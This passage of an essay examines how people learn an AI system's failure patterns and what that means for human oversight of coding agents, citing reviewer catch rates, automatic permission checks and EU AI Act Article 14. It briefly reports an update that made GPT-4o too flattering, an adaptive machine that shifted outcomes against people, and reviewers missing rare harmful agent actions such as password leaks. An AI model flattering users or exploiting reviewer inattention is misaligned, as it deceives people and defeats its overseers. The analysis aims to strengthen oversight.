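New versions can arrive much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If the clerk's employer switched to each new model on the day it came out, she would have about 42 working days with a version, or 2,100 claims at 50 a day. An adviser that failed once in 20 claims would make about 105 errors, which could be enough for her to learn a simple pattern. One that failed once in 1,000 would make about two. She might have longer, since employers don't have to switch immediately. But as AI systems become more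 accurate, people need more cases to learn where each version fails, and the next version may arrive before they have seen enough.

Some evidence suggests that people change their habits when they move to a new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied chat logs from 2023 and 2024 and found that users typically settled into a way of phrasing their requests within three to five sessions. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed again, which the researchers interpret as a return to exploration.

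That interpretation goes a little beyond what the comparison supports. Zhu and colleagues compared how much each person's last few GPT-3.5 requests differed from one another with how much they differed from that person's first few GPT-4 requests. Someone who switched at once from one fixed style to another would show the same increase without exploring. People may also have chosen GPT-4 for different kinds of task. And the logs show how people phrased their requests, not whether they could predict where either model would fail.

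Users who objected to losing GPT-4o described losing accumulated experience, among other things. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and used a language model to classify them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 28% said there was no equivalent alternative, and 11% mentioned personalised support or a history of working together. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". These posts come from people who cared enough to protest, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. They also don't show how well the protesters had understood GPT-4o's errors.

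A model can also change while keeping its name. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. Users who don't notice the switch will attribute the second model's answers to the one they chose, so some of what they believe about their chosen model will be based on the other model's behavior.

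### A partner that never stops changing

After a sudden update, the clerk can at least start observing a version that will stay the same for a while, but if the adviser learns continuously, her observations start going out of date as soon as she makes them.

Suppose the adviser's accuracy rises steadily from 60% to 90% over 300 claims, or by 0.1 points per claim. If the clerk gives every past outcome equal weight, she will end up thinking it is right about 75% of the time, 15 points too low. Under the delta rule, closing a larger share of the gap after each outcome keeps her estimate more current but makes it more erratic:

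| Share of the gap closed each time | How far the estimate lags | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 0.5 points | 14 points |

Keeping up with the adviser's accuracy on one kind of claim is even harder. If one claim in 20 is for hail, she will see only 15 hail claims while the adviser's accuracy on them rises by 30 points. If she closes 5% of the gap between her estimate and its actual accuracy after each one, her estimate will end up more than 20 points too low, even if it was right at the start.

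Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, ran a pilot study with agents that learned during use. COVID-19 kept them from recruiting volunteers, so the only participant was a member of the research team. He completed ten sessions over a month, each with nine five-minute trials. He earned points by standing in a warm spot, but had to leave it before a cold wind blew, which happened roughly every 20 seconds. In six of the nine trials, an agent learned to predict the wind and made his controller vibrate as a warning. The agent started learning from scratch in each of these trials.

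In a pilot study by Brenneis and colleagues, when the wind came at fixed intervals, one type of agent gave useful warnings after the second gust, while the other needed six or seven. The participant seemed to wait for the faster learner's warnings from about the second or third gust. With the slower one, he relied on his own timing throughout, even after its warnings had become useful. He may have decided early that it was no help, or he may have learned the rhythm by then and no longer needed the warnings. The researchers suggest that early experience may shape trust in a learning agent, but say the pilot is too limited to establish this.

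Because the agents started over in each trial, the participant could also have learned how they improve. He might have noticed, for example, that a warning means little in the first two minutes and more after that. This knowledge would go out of date more slowly than an estimate of the agent's current skill.

These agents learned only about the wind, so the participant's actions didn't affect them. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied machines that adapted to the person. In three experiments with 20 people each, participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on the machine's action, which they couldn't see. The machine had a different goal, so the two sides had to reach a compromise.

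In the first experiment, when the machine adjusted slowly, it and the person reached a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own action. When the machine adjusted quickly, the result shifted in the person's favour, because the person could in effect move first and let the machine follow.

In the third experiment, the machine changed its rule for responding to the person. It tried two slightly different rules, measured which served its own goal better, and moved further in that direction. Over repeated trials, this brought the result close to the machine's ideal and made it worse for the person. Participants still chose well given how the machine responded to them, but the machine had changed which choices were best for them. The experiments measured what people did, not what they believed about the machine, so participants may have adapted to it without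 understanding it.

A learning curve is harder to interpret when the person and the AI are both adapting. If the clerk's adviser learned from which recommendations she accepted, her acceptance rate could rise because it made more of the kind she tends to accept, even if she was no better at spotting its errors. To measure her understanding, a researcher would have to stop the adviser from learning for a few hundred claims and ask the clerk to predict whether it would be right on each one.

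## What the evidence means for human oversight

Someone who oversees an AI agent has to step in before it does harm. She can't examine every action thoroughly, so she skims most of them and looks closely at the few she predicts are likely to be harmful. Those predictions depend on knowing the agent's habits, so anything that makes its failures hard to learn also makes oversight hard.

### A reviewer and one harmful action in 1,000

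Suppose a reviewer checks 200 actions a day by a coding agent, which is software that can write code, run commands and change files. One action in 1,000 is harmful, so she sees a harmful one every five working days on average. By the rare-failure formula, she needs about 15 working days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she has to see three before she notices what they have in common, she needs between 31 and 32 working days for the same chance.

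If she recognises only half of the harmful actions she sees, both waits double:

| Harmful actions she recognises | Working days to recognise one | Working days to recognise three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 31 |
| 50% | 30 | 63 |
| 13.6% | 110 | 231 |
| 5% | 300 | 630 |

The last two rows use catch rates from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People don't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like, so the drop probably reflects failing attention more than poor understanding.

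Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so a developer guarding her own project might do better. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

If the reviewer did no better than the testers, she would review about 22 harmful actions in the 110 days and approve about 19 of them. Some would do visible damage, and she would learn from those, but she might never hear about a leaked password. The agent may also change before the 110 days are over. If a new version arrived after 42 working days, as could have happened between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, there is about a one-in-three chance that she wouldn't have recognised any of the old version's harmful actions.

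### Teaching people the failures in advance

The reviewer could learn the agent's limits in ten minutes from a written description, rather than taking months to discover them. But in the simulated surveillance mission, reading a description didn't significantly improve people's predictions of what the agent would do. Drivers also tend to forget limits they have read about but never encountered.

Selected examples give people practice in addition to the description. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested such examples with a simulated AI that answered questions about short passages. The AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people worked through nine examples, each on a different topic. After each example, they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, looked at two contrasting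 examples, and wrote down a lesson about when to use the AI. They then got 15 new questions without feedback, and could answer each one themselves or leave it to the AI. Their lessons were on the screen during this part.

Teaching made no difference to the average score. People taught with the examples scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct answers, and 50 people who had no teaching scored 57.6. But the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

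Only 25 of the 50 people had drawn the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. They may also have been more able or careful to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. Even the people who drew the right lessons often failed to follow what they had written.

In the later trial, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues told people the lesson instead of leaving them to work it out (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). An algorithm found groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. People tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

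Participants, 50 in each group, had to spot traffic lights in 20 blurred road images. Those who had the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who had none (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). That is about one more correct image in 20. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different algorithm, with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4%. This was not significantly better than the score without lessons, but it was not clearly worse than the score with them, so practice alone may account for part of the gain.

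Every group, including the one without lessons, had read a card describing the AI's limits, for example that the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. People who read the card but had no lessons did no better with the AI than people alone (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). The card may still have helped a little, since there was no comparison group that used the AI without reading it.

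The lessons made no difference in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. People scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Without the AI, they scored only 52.8%, so knowing where it was weak may have been little use to someone who couldn't answer the question herself. The reviewer has the same problem if she learns that her agent mishandles database permissions but doesn't understand them herself. Both trials tested people straight after the lessons, so we don't know how much they would have remembered a week later.

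### Help during the work

With a displayed confidence score, the reviewer could know where to look without learning the pattern herself. Suppose the agent marks 5% of its actions as uncertain, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. She would then read 10 actions a day closely instead of 200, and about one in 60 of the marked actions would be harmful. But a fifth of the harmful actions would be unmarked, and she would have less reason than before to look at them.

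A confidence score helps little if the agent is confident when it is wrong, as language models often are. Even a useful score may not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues showed everyone in the traffic-light trial the AI's confidence, and the people without lessons still did no better than the AI alone. In the question-answering task, people who were shown advice on when to use the AI but had no lessons scored 69.8%, about five points below those who had neither, although the difference wasn't significant after correction.

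Planted failures let the reviewer encounter apparently harmful actions more often. If her employer made one in every 100 actions a harmless test that looked harmful, she would need about three days, instead of more than 31, for a 95% chance of encountering three such actions. The employer could also tell her immediately about any tests she missed, so she would learn from those too. After 40 days she would have encountered about 80 tests. If she had caught 60 of them, her catch rate would be 75%, give or take ten points.

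The Anthropic experiment shows that planted failures can measure attention, but not whether they improve it, because each tester was given only one. Reviewers might also get better at spotting the failures their employer plants without getting better at spotting real ones.

Periodic drills test what the reviewer can do without the AI's help. If she relies on the agent's summary of each action, for example, a drill could hide the summaries for an hour. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Anderson and Zaza (2026) to pair AI-assisted tasks with tasks done after the AI is withdrawn. It also reviews evidence that such tests can reveal problems. Vicente and colleagues (2025) found that medical trainees who had received AI advice repeated the AI's systematic bias when they later decided alone, though they did slightly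 better on cases where the AI had been right. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies detected fewer growths without it.

None of this shows that drills prevent the loss. A reviewer may also score low in a drill only because she is missing a useful tool. To find out whether her own judgment has got worse, the employer needs her unaided score from before she started using the AI, or the scores of similar people who haven't used it.

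An update to the AI can suddenly make the reviewer's knowledge of it wrong, as happened to players of the assembly-line game. Retesting the reviewer on the first day after an update would reveal the problem before she relied on outdated assumptions to approve weeks of actions. The retest would have to include cases that the old version handled well. The game shows why a retest is needed, but none of its players were retested, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the benefit.

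Researchers have followed very few of these effects past the first day. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that remedies for over-reliance have mostly been tested within single sessions, and that a prompt to think again may lose its effect once people have seen it many times. The practice refresher in the waste-water experiment was still helping people a week later, but they were remembering a procedure. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study by Corbett and Tangen (2026) in which a corrective conversation with an AI still had an effect two months later. That conversation corrected misconceptions about psychology, whereas what people learn about an AI teammate can become outdated when its software is updated.

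### How experienced users supervise agents

Companies that sell coding agents can see how people's habits change over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its systems for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

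Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, a long run of harmless actions may have made experienced users complacent. Their more frequent interruptions suggest that they are still watching, but an interruption comes too late if the harmful command has already run. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

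Both readings could be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, who said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked it to. Those failures are frequent and easy to see, so experience should teach people to manage them, but it teaches much less about rare failures, such as a command that leaks a password once in 1,000 actions.

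The survey also found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The survey used a convenience sample and self-reported answers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

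We can't tell from approval rates which reading is right. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and it takes the first figure as a sign of reflexive clicking. But if one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users may also be right to check plans more carefully, since one bad plan can lead to dozens of bad actions. The test with the planted command is better evidence, and it suggests that paid testers, at least, were complacent.

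Independent records are just as ambiguous. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Code from sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything also introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as jointly written code, which suggests less scrutiny. But the projects developers hand over entirely may differ from those they work on jointly, and these figures show change over calendar time, not with each developer's experience.

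The best argument for fewer human checks is that an automatic check may do better. In the planted-command experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In August, Anthropic began making this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

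An automatic check also makes it harder for a person to learn to recognize harmful actions. If the check stopped 89% of them before they reached the reviewer, only about one in 9,000 of the actions she saw would be harmful. Even if she could recognize every harmful action, she would need 136 working days for a 95% chance of seeing one. Showing her the blocked actions would avoid this by giving her a steady supply of real examples.

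### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

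- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must also confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

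The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

An approval button lets the reviewer refuse an action, but it doesn't ensure that she understands what she is approving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from research on security warnings and Android permissions. Knowing about over-reliance may not protect her either, because the developers who knew of incidents more often approved actions without a close look. She also depends on the provider that builds the system and the deployer that uses it. As the deployer, her employer sets her workload of 200 actions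 a day, for instance. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer.

### Why hours of experience are not enough

An employer can't show that its reviewers understand a system's limitations just by recording how long they have used it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so someone could log 500 hours in about six months. An employer who knew only that total wouldn't know how many failures the person had met, how many they had recognised, or whether the agent had changed during that time. New owners of cars with adaptive cruise control became much more confident over six months, but their knowledge of its limits did not improve significantly.

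A test on unseen failures would measure her understanding directly. To be 95% sure that she would catch more than 80% of harmful actions, the employer would need to see her catch 14 out of 14, because someone who catches only 80% would do that less than 5% of the time. If she missed one, she would have to catch 21 out of 22. In ordinary work, 14 harmful actions would take 70 days to turn up, and nobody might notice the ones she missed. The employer could instead mix 14 harmful actions with 186 harmless ones and test her in a day, but would also have to count her false alarms.

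Some of the failures should be kinds that her training didn't cover. In the 2021 trial by Mozannar and colleagues, people who had been taught scored 70.9 on topics their examples hadn't covered, compared with 72.9 for untaught people. Each figure is uncertain by more than ten points, but there is no sign that the lessons helped with those topics.

The reviewer would probably do better in the test than in her ordinary work, because she would know she was being tested and about one in 14 actions would be harmful. Planting a few harmful actions in her ordinary work over several weeks would measure the difference. If she caught 90% in the test but only 20% in her ordinary work, more lessons about the agent would be unlikely to help. She would need fewer actions to review or more frequent breaks.
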